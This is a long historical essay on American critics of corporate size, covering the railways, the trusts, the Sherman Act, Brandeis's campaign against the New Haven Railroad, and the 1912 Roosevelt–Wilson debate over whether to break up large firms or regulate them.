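# The fear that institutions grow too large to understand or control: from the trusts of the 1900s to artificial intelligence

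## What critics of bigness claim, and the terms they use

Critics of bigness argue that an institution can become dangerous through size alone. Bigness means the size of a company or government, as distinct from its share of any market. The argument took its modern form in the United States between about 1870 and 1914, in reaction to the railways and to the manufacturing combinations then called trusts. Its best-known proponent was Louis Brandeis, a Boston lawyer who later sat on the Supreme Court. Critics have since applied the argument to federal agencies, banks, internet companies and the developers of artificial intelligence. Critics of bigness have made several different complaints, and much of the confusion in the debate comes from treating these as one.

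### The large firm after 1870

Early American corporations were small enough to be managed by one or two men who kept in touch with every part of the business. New England's biggest textile mill had at most 800 workers in the years before the Civil War, according to the textbook publisher Macmillan. The railways grew too large to run this way. The University of Groningen's *Managing Big Business* dates the change to the trunk lines of the 1850s, when the Erie Railroad had 4,000 employees spread over 500 miles of track and no single office handled its cash. The Pennsylvania Railroad employed more than 55,000 people by the 1870s and, as Cheape notes in *Working on the Railroad*, more than 110,000 by the early 1890s. The country's track doubled in the 1870s and nearly doubled again in the 1880s. Macmillan's *Railroads* puts the total in 1900 at over 193,000 miles, more than in all of Europe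 and Russia combined.

The historian Alfred Chandler wrote one of the most influential accounts of how such companies worked, *The Visible Hand* (1977). A railway had to maintain track and bridges, run trains on time and account for money across hundreds of miles, which required layers of salaried managers. Chandler argued, as Landes explains in *Alfred Chandler*, that managers took over from markets once the volume of business grew so large that they could coordinate it more cheaply. The hierarchy itself then became a source of permanence and growth, and over time its professionals grew separate from the owners.

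Manufacturing followed, for a related reason. The new machines for refining oil or rolling steel were very productive but also very expensive, so they were profitable only if materials flowed through them without a break. *The Last Autonomist* (Adelstein 2016) describes two waves of growth. From 1870 to the early 1890s, manufacturers combined with their rivals to prop up falling prices. In the 1890s, many of the survivors also bought their suppliers and distributors to keep the plants running. *The Problem of Bigness* (Lamoreaux 2019) counts about 1,800 firms that disappeared into nearly 160 combinations between 1896 and 1904. About a third of those combinations controlled more than 70 per cent of their markets from the start.

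### Trusts, holding companies and the Sherman Act

Most states, including Ohio, where the Standard Oil Company was chartered, did not let one corporation own stock in another. Standard's lawyers used an arrangement called a trust to combine companies despite this rule. Shareholders in the allied companies handed their shares, and the votes that came with them, to a board of trustees in return for certificates that entitled them to a portion of the pooled profits. The agreement of January 1882 covered the stock of forty corporations, according to the Supreme Court opinion that FindLaw reproduces. Nine trustees set the dividends and, according to the National Archives' *Sherman Anti-Trust Act (1890)*, elected the directors and officers of every company in the group.

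A holding company reaches the same end more simply. Its main business is owning controlling shares in other companies. New Jersey changed its law to permit this, and Standard moved there after the Ohio Supreme Court ordered it out of the trust in 1892. By 1911, according to Time's *The Standard Oil*, the New Jersey company owned practically all the stock of 38 others, and twelve men controlled a majority of its own stock. People kept using the word "trust" after the legal device fell out of use, and applied it to almost any large combination. Charles Francis Adams, a railway president, was already complaining in 1888 that everything was now a "trust".

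Congress answered with the Sherman Act, which passed the Senate by 51 votes to 1 and the House by 242 to 0 before President Benjamin Harrison signed it on 2 July 1890. Section 1 outlawed any contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade" between the states or with other countries. Section 2 made it a crime to monopolise any part of that trade, or to attempt or conspire to do so. Offenders faced a fine of up to $5,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The government could ask a court to stop a violation, and anyone injured by one could sue for three times the loss.

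The Sherman Act does not limit the size of a company. It also does not define words such as "trust" and "combination", so judges had to decide what the law meant. In 1895 the Supreme Court ruled that a company with about 98 per cent of the country's sugar refining had not violated the Act, reasoning that manufacture was not trade. In 1911 the Court adopted the rule of reason, under which the Act forbids only unreasonable restraints of trade.

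What Congress intended is still disputed. Senator John Sherman of Ohio did not object to size as such. In the Congressional Record for 21 March 1890, he defends an earlier draft of the bill and praises corporations as "the most useful agencies of modern civilization". He told the Senate that a combination facing free and fair competition had nothing to fear. He objected to trusts, which placed a whole industry under a few men or even one, on political as well as economic grounds, arguing that a country that would not endure a king should not submit to an "autocrat of trade". Half a century later Judge Learned Hand, ruling against the aluminium producer Alcoa, went further. He wrote that Congress had wanted to end great aggregations of capital because of "the helplessness of the individual before them". The legal scholar Robert Bork quotes this passage as a sign that Hand cared about more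 than the welfare of consumers. Sherman's speech supports Hand's view that Congress feared private power, but gives much less support to the idea that it opposed large capital in general.

### Bigness without monopoly, and monopoly without bigness

Monopoly is control of a market by one seller, however small. Adelstein's example is the only dentist in a rural area, who has more power over his prices than the steelmaker Andrew Carnegie ever had. He uses Carnegie Steel as the opposite case, a giant without a monopoly. In his account, Carnegie bought new plant when times were bad, cut his costs and sold at the market price rather than fixing it, making a larger profit than his rivals could. A law against monopoly would therefore cover the dentist but not Carnegie Steel, and a law against size would cover only Carnegie Steel.

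Americans of the period seldom distinguished between the two. Richard White, in *From Antimonopoly to Antitrust*, finds that they used "monopoly" so loosely that the word nearly lost its meaning, though its core idea was fairly steady: a monopolist was anyone who could deny others reasonable access to something they needed for their life or business. This loose usage predated the railways. Letwin's *Congress and the Sherman Antitrust Law* shows that President Andrew Jackson and his allies called the Bank of the United States a monopoly in the 1830s both because its charter promised that the federal government would create no other, which made it a monopoly in the strict sense, and because they considered it too big and too rich.

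The blurring was partly excusable because one condition can lead to the other. The Chicago meatpackers grew large by inventing a better way to supply beef. Gustavus Swift worked with an engineer on a refrigerated railway car so that he could slaughter cattle in the Midwest and ship only the beef. By 1887 his firm and three others supplied about 85 per cent of the dressed beef sold across state lines. Consumers got cheaper meat, but by the end of the decade the packers were fixing prices.

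### Four claims

Critics of bigness make at least four separate claims about very large institutions: they are inefficient, costing more or producing less than smaller ones would; no one can understand them; they stop responding to the people they serve; and they dominate other people and the state. Brandeis held most of these views. Adelstein summarizes him as arguing that bigness is inefficient, stifles the enterprise of ordinary people, frees owners from responsibility for what their firms do, and lets corporations take control of democratic government.

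Each claim needs its own evidence. The evidence on inefficiency is costs and output, and the early record fits the critics' claim poorly because many of the new firms undersold everyone else. Adelstein points out that opponents such as Brandeis came to see the low prices as part of the harm, since those prices drove small firms out of business.

Showing that no one understands an institution requires finding out what the people inside it knew. Landes writes that the Ford Motor Company estimated its income and outgoings by the height of piles of paper and had only a rough idea of its debts. This confusion probably owed more to the way one man ran Ford than to the company's size, since General Motors was also very large and its managers built a command structure that other manufacturers copied.

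The Pennsylvania Railroad shows why responsiveness and domination, which are easily confused, need to be distinguished. In 1886 its managers announced an insurance scheme that would eventually have been compulsory for most of the workforce. Hundreds of employees met along the line, and on 2 March more than 300 delegates confronted the general manager in Philadelphia. The company then made membership voluntary and dropped the medical examination as a condition of employment. One of the largest employers in the country could still respond to complaints, at least from skilled men backed by independent brotherhoods. Yet Pennsylvanians knew the company's lobbyist as the "51st senator" in a chamber of fifty, according to ExplorePAHistory's *Building Pennsylvania's Railroads*.

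A company can dominate others even when it is well managed and its prices are low. The price of refined oil fell from about 25 cents a gallon to less than 10 during the 1870s, Lamoreaux notes, while anger at Standard Oil grew. Its critics objected to the secret railway discounts it used to force rivals to sell out, and to the political influence its money might buy. In 1942 the economist Joseph Schumpeter argued that concentration would have the same political effects even if the giants were perfectly managed, because a nation that loses its small owner-managers loses voters with a direct stake in property and free contract.

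An invented bakery company with ten thousand shops shows that a large institution can be inefficient, impossible to understand, unresponsive or dominant without being the other three. If every order for flour crosses six desks and a loaf costs more to make than it costs the baker next door, the company is inefficient. The other complaints don't apply as long as the directors know about the desks, the shops change their bread when customers complain, and anyone who dislikes the company can buy, work or sell flour elsewhere. If the loaves are cheap and the customers happy, but the rules for ordering and delivery have piled up over forty years until nobody, including the chief executive, can say why the bread arrives each morning, only the claim about understanding is true. If the company runs cheaply on rules its managers know well but ignores every request for unsweetened bread, it is unresponsive,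 but it doesn't dominate anyone, because its rivals are open across the street. Finally, the company could make cheap bread, be well understood by its managers and replace stale loaves quickly, yet still dominate others because it is the only buyer for the wheat of a thousand farms and the agriculture minister calls its chairman before any farm bill goes to parliament.

The differences matter most when someone proposes a remedy. Fair competition ought to shrink a bakery that wastes money, but it won't shrink the one that dominates the farmers, which may have grown because it bakes good bread at a low price.

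### Who loses understanding or control

When critics say that "no one" understands or controls an institution, they usually mean that one of three groups does not. The heads run the institution from day to day. Its formal overseers are the owners, boards of directors, regulators and courts that have a legal right to direct or correct the heads. The public is everyone else the institution affects, including its customers, its workers and voters in the place where it operates.

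Control that one group loses can pass to another, as it did when Standard Oil's shareholders exchanged their stock for certificates and gave control to nine trustees. The men at the top understood the business, and outsiders feared it because they had so firm a grip on it. Courts can fail for lack of understanding. In 1912 a jury acquitted the directors of a company through which the big meatpackers had steadied their prices. Most newspapers concluded that the jurors, though they had the power to convict, had not been able to follow the technical side of the government's case. The papers also thought the jurors were reluctant to punish socially prominent men.

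Control does not always require understanding. An owner who knows nothing about refining can dismiss a refinery manager whose profits disappoint him, so the manager will try to please him. Standard Oil's trustees had this kind of control. They chose the officers of forty companies and did not need to follow the work of each. Sherman wanted the courts to treat corporations in a similar way. He told the Senate that no one could prove what a corporation intended, so judges should look at what its acts tended to do and restrain those that did harm.

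This kind of control works only if the owner can see the results he cares about before the damage is done, has the power to dismiss the manager, and has someone to replace him. The first condition is often the hardest to meet, because the figures an owner relies on usually come from the manager he is judging. If the manager can make the accounts look better than they should, or if a bad decision takes ten years to show, the owner may dismiss the wrong person or nobody. He then needs either some understanding of the work himself or an independent auditor who has it. It is also possible to understand a company without controlling it. A small shareholder may see from the accounts exactly what is going wrong but have too few votes to change it.

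## The New Haven Railroad and Brandeis's argument from human limits, 1892–1914

Louis Brandeis formed his views on bigness during a long fight with the New York, New Haven and Hartford Railroad (the New Haven). He attacked its finances from 1907, when it was taking over the Boston & Maine, the largest railroad in New England, until 1914, when the federal government forced the combination apart. He came to believe that the company had grown too large for any small group of men to run. But the New Haven was also a monopoly and heavily in debt, so it is hard to tell how much of its trouble came from size.

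### From railroad to holding company

The banker J. P. Morgan joined the New Haven's board in 1892. *A Curse of Bigness* (Brandeis, 1913), one of the magazine articles that became the book *Other People's Money*, describes the company at that time as a prosperous little railroad with 508 miles of line. It had $25 million in capital liabilities (the stock and debt it had issued) and paid a 10 per cent dividend. By 1899 it had merged with or leased enough other lines to reach 2,017 miles, and its capital liabilities had grown to about $80 million.

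After that the railroad itself stopped growing. In 1913 it had 1,997 miles of line, twenty fewer than in 1899, yet its capital liabilities had risen to about $426 million. About $10 million a year of the new money paid for track, bridges and equipment. The New Haven also became a holding company, spending more than $200 million on the stock and other securities of some 121 other companies, which ran railways, steamships, trolleys, gasworks, waterworks and electric lighting.

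The New Haven Railroad's purchases gave it control of most transport in New England. In *The New Haven*, published in the Boston Journal (1912), Brandeis wrote that in eight years the railroad had bought or gained an interest in nearly 5,000 miles of other companies' railways, more than 1,700 miles of trolley line and five steamship lines. Boston had only one railway system, while Chicago had nineteen and New York had eight.

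Massachusetts had tried to prevent this with laws that forbade the company to issue stock without the state's consent, issue more bonds than stock, buy steamship lines or consolidate with other companies. Brandeis wrote that the New Haven did all these things anyway, claiming rights under the laws of another state. Massachusetts and Rhode Island also passed laws to let in a competitor, the Grand Trunk, whose line came down from Canada. The New Haven then reached an arrangement with the Grand Trunk, and construction stopped.

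But the merger had honest supporters. Abrams (1962), in *Brandeis and the New Haven-Boston & Maine Merger Battle Revisited*, found that many reformers whom Brandeis admired and had worked with favoured it. They saw a commercial crisis in Massachusetts and thought a stronger railroad was part of the answer. Exports through the port of Boston had fallen from $130 million in 1901 to $86 million in 1902, and stayed low for several years. Abrams also warns that the standard histories of the fight appear to rest on Brandeis's own papers and to leave out the other side's, including those of Charles Mellen, the New Haven's president.

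### Wrecks, debts and burned books

The New Haven began to have a series of wrecks. One at Bridgeport, Connecticut, in 1911 happened at a crossover, a short track connecting two parallel lines. The Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator, found the crossover too short and recommended removing it. The company left it unchanged, and Brandeis blamed this decision for a second wreck, at Westport, in 1912. In September 1913 one express ran into the back of another near North Haven, killing 21 passengers. The Connecticut Digital Newspaper Project's *Combinations and the Commerce Commission* (2016) puts the deaths in New Haven wrecks during 1913 at 37 passengers and 198 employees.

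The Commission held the train crews directly to blame for the North Haven crash. It also wrote that experience had shown the public had been wrong to trust the directors, both as "magicians in the art of finance" and as experts in running great railways.

Meanwhile, the company was running out of money. Brandeis (1913), in *The Failure of Banker-Management*, reported that in five of the previous six years it had paid more in dividends than it earned. It borrowed to cover the gap and to pay for its purchases. Over nine years its debts and guarantees grew from about $14 million to $300 million, while the stock in public hands nearly doubled. Short-term notes are the riskiest part of such a debt, because the borrower must keep finding new lenders. The New Haven and the Boston & Maine together owed about $10 million in such notes in June 1910 and more than $70 million in 1913.

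In April 1913 Morgan's son told Mellen that the directors had voted to remove him, and Mellen resigned that July. By the end of the year both railroads had skipped their dividends after generations of unbroken payments. The loss fell on thousands of small investors across New England who had thought railway stock was completely safe.

The Commission's investigators then tried to find out where the money had gone. In the oddest transaction they examined, Mellen bought a majority of the Boston & Maine's shares through a subsidiary, then sold them to John Billard, a Connecticut coal merchant, when regulators threatened to intervene. Billard was worth about $30,000, but a bank tied to Morgan lent him $14 million. He later sold the shares to a new holding company, which the New Haven controlled through another subsidiary, and kept a profit of $2.7 million. At a hearing in 1914, the New Haven's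 treasurer said he did not know whether Billard had been acting for the railroad all along.

The Commission reported on 11 July 1914. *Public Ownership of Railroads* (Todd, 1919), a statement to the Senate by a campaigner for government ownership, quotes the report's description of the New Haven. The company had more than 300 subsidiaries "in a web of entangling alliances with each other", many of them apparently designed by lawyers it had hired for concealment. (Brandeis's figure of 121 covers only the companies it acquired after the railroad reached its full length.) People had burned books, letters and documents, and some witnesses refused to answer until they faced criminal proceedings.

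This is weak evidence that nobody understood the New Haven. Outsiders clearly could not follow it, and its treasurer either could not or would not explain its most important deal. But whoever burned the account book presumably had a fair idea of what was in it. At least part of the confusion was deliberate, and a much smaller company could have done the same.

### Brandeis's argument from human limits

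Brandeis thought the company's managers would have failed even if they had been honest. His reasoning started from a general claim in *Trusts and Efficiency* (Collier's Weekly, 1912) that every line of business has a "unit of greatest efficiency". A firm gains by growing up to this size, but beyond it the disadvantages of size outweigh the advantages. He thought people could discover the right size only by experience, because it varies between industries, between firms in the same industry and over time.

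The disadvantages arise because somebody has to be in charge. A good organisation lets one manager run far more than he could alone, since other people gather the facts and carry out his orders. But Brandeis held that no organisation can supply the "combined judgment, initiative, enterprise and authority" of a chief executive. For the firm to act with one purpose, the important questions must all reach the same few people. They need time to learn the facts and see how they fit together, and their time is limited however many clerks and departments the firm adds.

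In the Boston Journal article, Brandeis applied this argument to the New Haven and made it more precise. He thought the main difficulty was the variety of local questions rather than mileage. On a western railroad the same problem recurred along the line, so a manager could often settle it with one general rule. In old, crowded New England, almost every serious question was particular to one property and one town. Running a trolley company in Connecticut taught a manager little about running a steamship line to Philadelphia. Separate groups of officers had once handled most of these questions, but now a few New Haven officials had to handle them all. Brandeis wrote that managing so many properties well "surpasses human capacity". He expected new managers to make the same kinds of mistakes as the old ones if the company stayed as it was.

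Past the point of greatest efficiency, each addition to a firm costs more in administration than it saves, which economists call a diseconomy of scale. Adelstein quotes Brandeis saying in 1915 that the cost of organisation and administration eventually rises much faster than the volume of business. He credits Brandeis with an early version of bounded rationality, the idea that one person can know, attend to and work out only so much.

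If this argument is right, smaller and better-run competitors should have stopped the giant firms from growing so large. Brandeis concluded that the giants had avoided competition by buying their rivals, obtaining special rates from the railways or using their hold on the market to set prices. His best evidence came from the tobacco trust. In 1908 its cigar business, with about an eighth of the national market, earned 4 per cent on its tangible assets, while its smoking-tobacco subsidiaries, with three-quarters of their market, earned 103.5 per cent. The same able men ran every department with the same money behind them, so good management can hardly explain the difference.

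Brandeis also thought that the largest companies were already losing ground. The sugar trust's share of the country's sugar refining fell from 90 per cent in 1892 to 42 per cent in 1912, even though it received favourable railway rates and bought into competitors. He concluded that the government did not need to decide how large a company should be. If it stopped unfair practices, oversized companies would shrink to an efficient size. He helped shape the Clayton Act of 1914 along these lines, and it listed forbidden practices without limiting company size.

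The tobacco figures show that the trust made its largest profits where it controlled the market, but they do not show that its size made it wasteful, as Brandeis needed them to. A company can be both efficient and able to overcharge. Daniel De Leon's *Brandeis and Efficiency* (1912) answered him from the socialist side within weeks. De Leon agreed that a firm could grow without becoming more efficient, but he thought the real question was whether society could produce as much as it needed without large firms. He compared firms to armies. A small army under a good captain may beat a large one under a bad captain, but De Leon pointed out that large armies can have good captains too.

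### Harriman and the directors with forty-eight companies

Brandeis cited Edward Harriman, who joined the executive committee of the Union Pacific Railroad in 1897, as an able executive who took on too much. The company straightened its tracks, lowered its grades and rebuilt its bridges, paying for nearly all of this out of earnings. Harriman later became a director of 27 railroads with 39,354 miles of line. The Interstate Commerce Commission said in 1907 that he could travel from New York to China and back as far as Kansas City using only ships and trains he controlled.

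Harriman gave his other railroads less attention. Brandeis argued that he had too many interests to do for them what he had done for the Union Pacific and the Southern Pacific. The Chicago & Alton, which Harriman helped manage from 1899 to 1907, never regained the prosperity it had before he and his associates took control. He died in 1909 at the age of 61, from overwork according to Brandeis. An equipment scandal at the Illinois Central came to light within months of his death.

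Harriman's career does suggest a limit to what one man can manage, but a very high one. By Brandeis's own account, he made a success of two great western systems at once. His record elsewhere is harder to interpret because he was a director of many of these railroads but did not run them all himself, so a scandal at one of them might have had nothing to do with how tired he was.

The New Haven's directors were a clearer case of men without enough time. In *The Inefficiency of the Oligarchs*, Brandeis (1914) identified three who had really directed the company during its decline: Morgan, the banker George F. Baker and William Rockefeller of Standard Oil. All were elderly and had large businesses of their own. Morgan was also a director of 48 other corporations, Baker of 48 and Rockefeller of 37, and many of these had subsidiaries. Brandeis thought a businessman of average ability would have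 done better, because he would have had time to study the company and no other interest to serve.

This is persuasive about the three directors, but it is separate from the argument about bigness. Morgan was short of time because he held 49 directorships, and he would have been just as short of time if all 49 companies had been small. A rule against holding so many posts would have solved that problem without making the New Haven smaller.

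### Responsibility as part of freedom

Brandeis also objected to bigness for a reason that did not depend on efficiency. In 1911 he said that a corporation might be too large to be efficient and that, efficient or not, it might be too large "to be tolerated" by people who wanted to be free. *The Curse of Bigness* (Wu 2018), a sympathetic account by a legal scholar, traces this objection to his belief that the purpose of both democracy and the economy was to develop people's characters and abilities.

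Brandeis thought people develop mainly by having responsibility. Running a shop means weighing risks, dealing fairly with others and living with the results, and someone who only carries out orders gets little practice at any of this. He expected this to affect politics, since a democracy needs citizens who are used to making up their own minds. He did not think good wages could make up for a lack of responsibility. *Islands of Conscious Power* (Adelstein 1989) quotes his 1915 testimony that the country could have all the material things it wanted and still "have a nation of slaves". In a 1922 letter he wrote that workers should help run businesses and eventually take full responsibility for them, as members of a cooperative do. On the Supreme Court he continued to defend small business, in his dissent in *Liggett v. Lee* (1933), and he opposed the large federal programmes of the New Deal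 for similar reasons.

Steel prices cannot refute this argument, but it rests on a factual claim, that responsibility at work makes better citizens. Brandeis supported that claim mostly with examples, such as the Greek historian Herodotus's remark that the Athenians fought better once they were rid of their tyrants. The argument also supports small firms less clearly than he supposed, because the owner of a workshop with ten employees may make every decision himself.

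Brandeis was not consistent about it either. He was enthusiastic about scientific management, the engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor's system in which managers study each job and tell workers exactly how to do it. Adelstein finds this enthusiasm hard to reconcile with the rest of Brandeis's thought, because the system moved responsibility from workers to managers. Even a small factory run this way would have given its workers little of the freedom Brandeis wanted for them.

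### Whether small scale has a price

Adelstein accepts much of the argument from human limits, agreeing that people's capacities are limited and that firms stop growing when growth no longer pays. But he rejects the assumption that firms reach this point early. Firms with expensive machinery grew very large before 1911 without unreasonable restraints of trade. They kept growing for about sixty years under the rule of reason, and many shrank or failed after 1970, when technology and competition changed. He concludes that businesses can grow efficiently to a colossal size and shrink again when conditions change. Mass production lowered their costs, organisation did more than Brandeis expected to make up for individual weakness, and customers wanted cheap goods.

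Brandeis's own statements support this objection. He had said that only experience could show the most efficient size, so he could not know in advance that the giants exceeded it. He also described Andrew Carnegie, who ran a giant steel company, as the most efficient manufacturer the world had ever seen, able to sell steel for several dollars a ton less than anyone else. He credited this to Carnegie's genius. That fits his view that success depends on the person at the top, but it also means that one person could run a very large company extremely well.

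His distinction between western and New England railroads suggests a more defensible version of the argument. The number of different kinds of decisions managers face may be what overloads them. A steelworks repeats the same operations all day, so it can grow very large before its managers are overloaded, whereas a company that runs trolleys, ferries and gasworks would reach that limit sooner. This would explain why Carnegie did well and the New Haven did badly.

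But Brandeis also admired the English Cooperative Wholesale Society, which doesn't fit this version. It supplied 1,399 local cooperative societies, milled flour, made shoes and clothing, grew tea in Ceylon, ran a bacon factory in Denmark, sold insurance and had its own bank and steamships. Its annual turnover was about $150 million, more than that of any American railroad except the Pennsylvania and the New York Central. Brandeis praised it for its 32 full-time directors, whom delegates of the local societies elected each year, and noted that the local societies were free to buy elsewhere if its prices were too high. He seems to have thought that a huge and varied business could work well if its directors gave it their whole time and its customers could leave, neither of which was true of the New Haven.

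If Adelstein is right, people who want an economy of small firms must accept higher prices and fewer goods. Brandeis had hoped to avoid this choice because he expected fair competition to produce small firms anyway, but he came to see that it had not. In a 1926 letter, he complained that the consumer "lies not only supine, but paralyzed". Adelstein interprets the public's behaviour as a choice of abundance over independence.

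A critic might say, with some justification, that Adelstein reads too much into what people bought. A shopper who prefers a town with small bakeries may still buy the cheaper loaf, because she knows that paying more would not keep the small bakery open unless thousands of others did the same. Adelstein's argument from politics is stronger, because voters and legislators could have limited the size of companies for everyone at once and did not. The historian Thomas McCraw made a related criticism of Brandeis, whom he thought too rigid to see the benefits of large firms. Wu replies that Brandeis was a public advocate fighting a well-funded campaign and that his rigidity was a matter of principle. This may excuse the way Brandeis argued, but it does not settle whether the large firms were efficient.

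### Size, monopoly or bad finance

Brandeis separated the causes of the New Haven's decline more carefully than many of his followers have. In the Boston Journal article, he called monopoly the fundamental cause and excessive bigness probably the most potent of the secondary causes. A year later, in *The Failure of Banker-Management*, he blamed the bankers most.

The evidence for monopoly as an explanation is strong. Charles Prouty, the Interstate Commerce commissioner who investigated the company, blamed all of its financial misfortunes on its plan to control New England's transport. The company "bought what must be had and paid what must be paid". A buyer that needs every competitor cannot refuse a bad price, as an ordinary investor can. Monopoly also helps to explain the slow and unreliable freight service that Brandeis complained of, since merchants in Boston had no other railroad to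 use.

Bad finance turned these expensive purchases into a disaster. The company paid dividends it had not earned and relied on short-term loans. Morgan's bank sold the company's securities while Morgan sat on its board, so he helped decide on borrowing that would bring his bank commissions. Nobody inside the company seems to have been able to stop him. The New York, Westchester & Boston, a railroad with no terminal in New York, cost the New Haven $1.5 million a mile and was losing $100,000 a month. Mellen told Prouty that he had never been enthusiastic about it but had yielded to people whose judgement he trusted more, and that refusing might have made no difference. *Wrecking a Railroad*, a newspaper report of his later testimony, describes a "meek and absolute deference" to Morgan.

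Some of the losses had other causes. Abrams notes that the Boston & Maine's finances were weak before the New Haven took over, contrary to what Brandeis believed. A 1912 Commission decision also forced New England's railroads to raise their rates on imports bound for the West, which probably hurt both companies.

The evidence that size itself was to blame is weaker. When the wrecks happened, the railroad had not grown in length since 1899, and other American railroads were much larger. Brandeis called the Pennsylvania "generally well-managed", though he wondered whether it too had become too big. The Commission had told the New Haven about the problem with the crossover at Bridgeport, so managers knew about it. Overworked executives might still have put the letter aside, and buying 121 companies must have taken time away from running the railroad. But Wu blames the wrecks on cuts in staff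 and other costs, which Morgan made to produce the returns he had promised to shareholders. If so, the wrecks were another result of the company's finances. Size probably made things worse at the New Haven, but nothing in the record shows that an honest and solvent company with the same properties would have failed.

The remedies mainly targeted the New Haven's purchases. After investigating the company, the Commission recommended banning railroads from spending money on anything outside their own operation and improvement, and requiring federal approval for any purchase of another railroad. In 1914 the Justice Department threatened an antitrust suit, and the company split into its main parts. This restored separate ownership, but the Boston & Maine's older weaknesses gave reason to doubt that separation alone would make it a good railroad. The government also prosecuted 21 leading businessmen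 and financiers for conspiring to violate the Sherman Act. By the time the case ended in 1916, some had immunity, the jury had acquitted others, and the rest were awaiting a retrial that never took place.

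## Standard Oil and US Steel: break up the trusts or supervise them, 1911–1920

The Justice Department's threat to sue the New Haven was credible because the government had used the Sherman Act three years earlier to break up Standard Oil and American Tobacco. But the Supreme Court had changed its interpretation of what the Act forbade, and in 1920 it refused to break up US Steel, the largest industrial company. In the 1912 presidential election, Woodrow Wilson had proposed restoring competition, while Theodore Roosevelt had proposed a federal commission to supervise giant companies.

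### The Supreme Court and the small dealer

The U.S. Supreme Court's best-known defence of small business came in an 1897 railroad case, *United States v. Freight Association*, usually called Trans-Missouri. Several railroads had agreed to keep freight rates up after a price war. Justice Rufus Peckham, writing for the majority, read the Sherman Act literally, so that any contract restraining trade between the states was illegal even if the rates it set were reasonable.

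Peckham also discussed manufacturing trusts, though the case did not involve them. He accepted that a combination might lower prices, perhaps permanently, by saving the expense of running many separate companies. But he thought it could still harm the country by ruining "small dealers and worthy men" who had spent their lives in the trade. He acknowledged that progress also ruined people, as when railways put stagecoach and canal workers out of their jobs, and he called such losses an unavoidable result of improvement. He thought a combination was different because its purpose was to control a product, and it could raise the price again whenever it liked. He also objected that a man who had run his own business would become a servant of the corporation, with no say in its policy.

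The last objection anticipates Brandeis's argument about responsibility, but it fits badly with the distinction Peckham had just drawn. A craftsman ruined by a better machine may also end up working under someone else's orders. Large firms also often introduced the new methods, as the Chicago meatpackers did with the refrigerated railway car, so a judge would have had trouble saying whether the new method or the firm's size had ruined a local butcher.

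In 1904 Justice John Harlan proposed a simpler test in the case of Northern Securities, a holding company that had put two competing railroads under one control. The government won. According to Adelstein, Harlan and three colleagues read the Act as forbidding any merger that reduced the number of active competitors in a market. Judges could have used this rule to stop almost any merger between rivals, but not to stop a company from growing by building its own plants. Harlan never found a fifth vote for it. Peckham had changed sides by then and cared more about protecting companies' freedom to make contracts.

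The obvious problem with the literal reading was that every contract restrains trade a little. If a baker agrees to buy all his flour from one miller for a year, other millers can't sell him flour until the year ends. Edward White, who had dissented in Trans-Missouri in 1897, was Chief Justice by 1911 and had a majority for the rule of reason. The U.S. Supreme Court's Standard Oil decision limited Trans-Missouri wherever the two conflicted.

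Standard Oil lost anyway. *The Antitrust Curse of Bigness* (Orbach and Campbell Rebling, 2012) reports that its share of the country's oil refining rose from 10 per cent in 1870 to between 90 and 95 per cent in 1880. The justices objected to how it had kept this position. It had absorbed the means of transport and divided the country into districts, giving each to one of its own companies. American Tobacco had spent millions buying factories to close them, and had made the sellers promise not to compete. The Court ordered both companies dissolved. The decisions also gave other large companies a good defence if they had not used such methods.

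Brandeis accepted the rule of reason, although he was the country's leading critic of bigness. He helped Senator Robert La Follette draft a bill that kept the rule and listed the practices that broke it. He expected oversized firms to shrink once the law stopped unfair practices, so he saw no need for a limit on size. But this left him without a legal remedy for an oversized firm that competed fairly and did not shrink.

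### Roosevelt's commission

Roosevelt, president from 1901 to 1909, ran in 1912 as the candidate of the new Progressive Party. He thought the dissolutions of 1911 had been a farce. Standard Oil's shareholders had received shares in each of the separate companies, so the same people owned them all. In his speech to the party's convention, *Address by Theodore Roosevelt* (1912), he complained that prices had risen, that independent firms were in more danger than before and that the wrongdoers' property had gained in value. He concluded that the government could not control great corporations by a series of lawsuits.

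He proposed a national industrial commission with power over every large company that traded across state lines. It would inspect their books, publish their misconduct and control their share issues, so that promoters could no longer sell stock not backed by anything of value. A company could ask the commission in advance whether a plan was legal. Only companies that joined the scheme voluntarily and obeyed the commission's orders would be safe from prosecution under the Sherman Act.

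Roosevelt's evidence was the Interstate Commerce Commission, which he thought had achieved far more with the railways than the Sherman Act had with the trusts. The example was mixed, since the New Haven railroad had ignored the commission's advice about the crossover at Bridgeport, but Roosevelt was asking for stronger powers. He also endorsed Charles Van Hise, the president of the University of Wisconsin, who argued that a country with outdated laws against concentration would fall behind in world markets. Roosevelt pointed to Germany, where government and large firms worked together. The journalist Herbert Croly had made a similar case for large firms in *The Promise of American Life* (1909), but he wanted to repeal the Sherman Act, while Roosevelt wanted to keep and strengthen it.

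He promised to "penalize conduct and not size", but in the same passage he said that all very big business, however honest, was dangerous enough to need thorough government control. Under his plan, the government would permanently supervise very large companies because of their size.

### Wilson's objection

Wilson, the Democratic candidate, advised by Brandeis, called his programme the New Freedom. He did not object to every large company either. "I am for big business, and I am against the trusts," he said in *Woodrow Wilson's Progressive Program*. He distinguished a big business, which had beaten its competitors by making things better or more cheaply, from a trust, which had bought them out or combined with them.

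Wilson argued against the commission in Standard Ebooks' *Benevolence, or Justice?*, a chapter of the 1913 book based on his campaign speeches. If officials tell companies how to run their business, he argued, the companies have every reason to get control of the officials. He thought the trusts had largely done this already. He compared the plan to a partnership in which the government was the senior partner but the monopolies, as junior partner, had most of the energy and talent. The government would have to contend with them to stay in charge, and he doubted that it would win. He thought workers would be worse off too, because their employers would be acting with a federal licence.

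He also asked why the trusts liked the idea. George Perkins, who had organised the steel and harvester trusts, was one of Roosevelt's most prominent backers, and Elbert Gary, the chairman of US Steel, had suggested the same method. Their support may suggest that they hoped to capture the regulator, but a company may also want one just so that it knows in advance what is legal. Roosevelt responded briefly to the danger of capture, saying that if the commissioners gained more power, they and the president would have to become more fully responsible to the voters. That is difficult because most voters don't follow any of the rulings that a steel company tracks closely.

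Roosevelt argued that Wilson's Democratic platform was impractical. Enforcing it would abolish every business of any size or efficiency, he said, and since nobody would really do that, it would lead only to occasional prosecutions that frightened honest businessmen and hardly troubled dishonest ones with good lawyers. Wilson replied that the trusts could not hold their markets without monopoly, so the country would lose nothing by ending it. He wanted the government to police industry as Glasgow lit and patrolled the corridors of its tenements, so that newcomers could enter safely and compete.

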